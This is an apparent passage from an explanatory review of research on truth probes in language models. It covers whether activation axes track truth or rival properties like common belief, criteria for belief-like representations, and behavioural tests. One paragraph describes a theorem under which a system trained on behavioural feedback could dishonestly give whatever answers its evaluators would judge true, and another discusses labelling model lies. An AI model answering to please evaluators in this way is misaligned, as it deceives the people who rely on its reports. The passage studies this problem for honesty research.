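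Researchers can remove some of these properties from the data, as they did by adding negated sentences, but they can't remove all of them without using statements that nobody can label reliably. Wrong labels would favour a rival property. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's science facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider not clearly true. If that claim is labelled "true", an axis for common belief fits the label better than an axis for truth does.

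Marks and Tegmark accept this limit and list "verifiable" and "commonly believed" among the features they can't rule out. They chose simple, uncontroversial statements because a model is likely to have the relevant information, so a failed probe would not merely reflect the model's ignorance. Controversial statements would better separate truth from these features, but both the labels and the model's knowledge would be in doubt.

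The argument shows only that a probe could have found something other than truth. A rival property also has to be available in the activations, and a feature like "true and easily verified online" may do little to help a model predict text. Truth is more plausible because representing it can help with prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, a model trained on artificial data first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements, which lowered its prediction error. However, representing what the writer believes could also help. Someone who holds one popular misconception may well repeat another, so a model has to track the writer's views as well as the facts to predict such text well.

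Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, one that reports its best guess, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine. An honest system could earn the same rewards as one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that examine activations. But a supervised probe faces a similar problem, since its labels also cover only what people can judge.

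### Why consistency can't single out truth

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many properties besides truth meet its consistency requirement. For any property, including combinations such as "true and commonly believed", the probability that a sentence has it and the probability that it lacks it add up to one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's requirements. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever a question mentions a city, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both penalties are zero even though the probe has no information about the answers. In their experiments, the label-free methods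 they tested found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, so these methods can find truth only when it is the most prominent feature.

Further logical tests would exclude some rival interpretations of the axis. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. A majority believes A and a majority believes B, but only one person believes "A and B". An axis for majority belief would therefore sometimes violate the rules for conjunctions. But an axis for what one consistent person believes, or for what is true in a coherent work of fiction, would pass every logical test.

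### From information to belief

Even an axis that follows truth perfectly may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own. A probe's outputs can likewise be correct without playing any part in what the model does.

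A probe's probabilities may not reflect the model's confidence. Training sets a supervised probe's probabilities to reduce the probe's error, whatever the model's confidence. In contrast-consistent search, the confidence penalty pushes the probabilities to extremes. For a contrast pair, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of only 0.0001, so training favors the extreme values even if the model is unsure.

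Some researchers doubt that a language model can have beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two versions of this view. Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others. He thought it could contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he considered it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" something.

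Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments confuse a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might do so partly by tracking what is true. This doesn't show that any model has beliefs. Some environments don't reward accurate beliefs, and some even favour creatures that form none, so Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the question is largely empirical. They also leave open one part of the sceptical case, whether a language model's internal variables amount to a model of the world that could be true or false.

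### Criteria for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that an empirical test should check. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Requirement | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded verdicts are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs. | Other properties coincide with truth on statements that people can label. |
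| Coherence | The verdicts fit together across negations, combinations and paraphrases. | The beliefs of one consistent person would also fit together. |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects. | Scientific acceptance could be just as uniform. |
| Use | The model uses the representation as one would use a belief to decide what to output. | The expected effect depends on the model's goals, which are unknown. |

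To illustrate use, they describe a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" made the model recommend the newspaper, this would be evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. This test is harder than changing a true-or-false verdict, which steering along truth axes already does, because the recommendation never mentions truth.

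Accuracy is the most debatable criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it by comparing the task to interpreting an unknown language, where an interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room. But a model trained on deliberately false text could have reasonable beliefs that are nearly all wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that requiring reasonable beliefs would be philosophically more appealing, but they choose accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test.

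Uniformity is required partly for convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein saw as weak evidence against uniformity. Better decoding methods might reveal uniformity that a single axis misses. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that perhaps no representation meets the criteria, and they think that describing models as having beliefs would then be much less useful.

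### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this approach would work for language models, because the models' behaviour is limited and they can't benefit from winning a bet.

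In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number per case, the supposed degree of belief, could predict a model's outputs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they requested 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred the number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. They required the probability of each decision to rise or fall steadily with the number, so that the number could not encode arbitrary behaviour.

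These predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of outputs correctly in the most capable models, but were much less accurate in weaker ones. Adding a second number per case did not detectably improve the predictions. *The MASK Benchmark* similarly defends attributing beliefs to models, partly on the grounds that its consistency checks succeed more often in larger models.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle whether interpretationism is correct, and their results show why people still disagree about it. A simple program that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would pass their test perfectly. An interpretationist can say that the program has a very limited belief about the patient, while a sceptic can conclude that the test is too easy. The study also doesn't show whether the inferred number corresponds to a truth axis, because it doesn't examine activations.

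It is also unclear whose belief the axis would represent. Schouten and colleagues note that a truth probe could track the beliefs of a person mentioned in the text. Farquhar and colleagues expect future label-free methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining a "default belief" as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question and discard the question if the assistant's answer is wrong. This gives clean labels for lies, but every remaining default belief is also true, so the test can't distinguish an axis for what the assistant believes from one for what is true.

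### A false statement that most people believe

Suppose most people believe that the colour red makes bulls angry. The claim is false, because bulls react to the movement of the cape. A researcher fits an axis to uncontroversial statements about cities and Spanish words, then applies it to this claim. The table shows where the claim should fall on the axis for each property the axis might track. The expected position depends on whether the model has learned that the claim is a misconception.

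| Property the axis follows | Model has learned the correction | Model has learned only the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| What the model itself takes to be true | False | True |
| What scientists accept, according to the model | False | True |
| What is both true and commonly believed | False | True |
| What most people believe | True | True |
| What sounds plausible | True | True |

If the claim falls at the "true" end, the axis may follow common belief, or the model may share the misconception. Asking the model a neutral question about the claim would help distinguish these cases, but that relies on the output the probe was meant to check. If the claim falls at the "false" end, common belief and plausibility are poor explanations, but the first three properties all remain possible explanations.

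Probes also make mistakes. Suppose an axis that tracks the model's own verdict puts such claims at the "false" end 90% of the time, and an axis that tracks common belief does so 10% of the time. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, one "false" result makes the first nine times as likely as the second. That result doesn't help distinguish the model's own verdict from scientific acceptance, because both predict it.

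The axis could also follow a mixture of truth and common belief. Suppose truth adds or subtracts 0.6 and common belief adds or subtracts 0.4. True statements that most people believe then score 1, and false statements that most people reject score −1. The claim about bulls, which is false but commonly believed, scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. It still counts as false, even though common belief has 40% of the weight.

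A larger test would include many misconceptions and true statements that most people reject, perhaps that bananas are botanically berries. An axis for "true and commonly believed" should put these surprising truths at the "false" end, while an axis for truth should not. Even this design can't separate truth from expert acceptance, because the researcher needs experts or reference works to label the statements. Cho and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA show that activations can hold information separating truth from popular error. But they trained their probes on TruthfulQA's labels, so the result doesn't show which property an axis fitted to uncontroversial statements would follow.

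The closest test of such an axis is in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which applies probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data to claims that people once believed but that are now considered false, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1, these outdated claims scored 0.43 in a 70-billion-parameter model trained to play historical figures. Claims accepted then and still considered true scored 0.86. The training had raised the outdated claims' score by only 0.05, so they probably scored well above ordinary false statements before it.

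Past belief explains little of that, because other false claims about the same subjects scored nearly as high. An axis separating the two kinds of falsehood was almost perpendicular to the truth axis (cosine similarity −0.003). The probe may instead respond to plausibility, or the model may be less certain about these subjects than about cities. Few people believe in the aether today, so the experiment doesn't test current common belief.

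The researchers also checked the scores against the model's behaviour by having it assert outdated claims and then challenging them. The model defended about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The link is weak, but it connects the axis to how the model behaves, which a score on the aether claim alone could not do.
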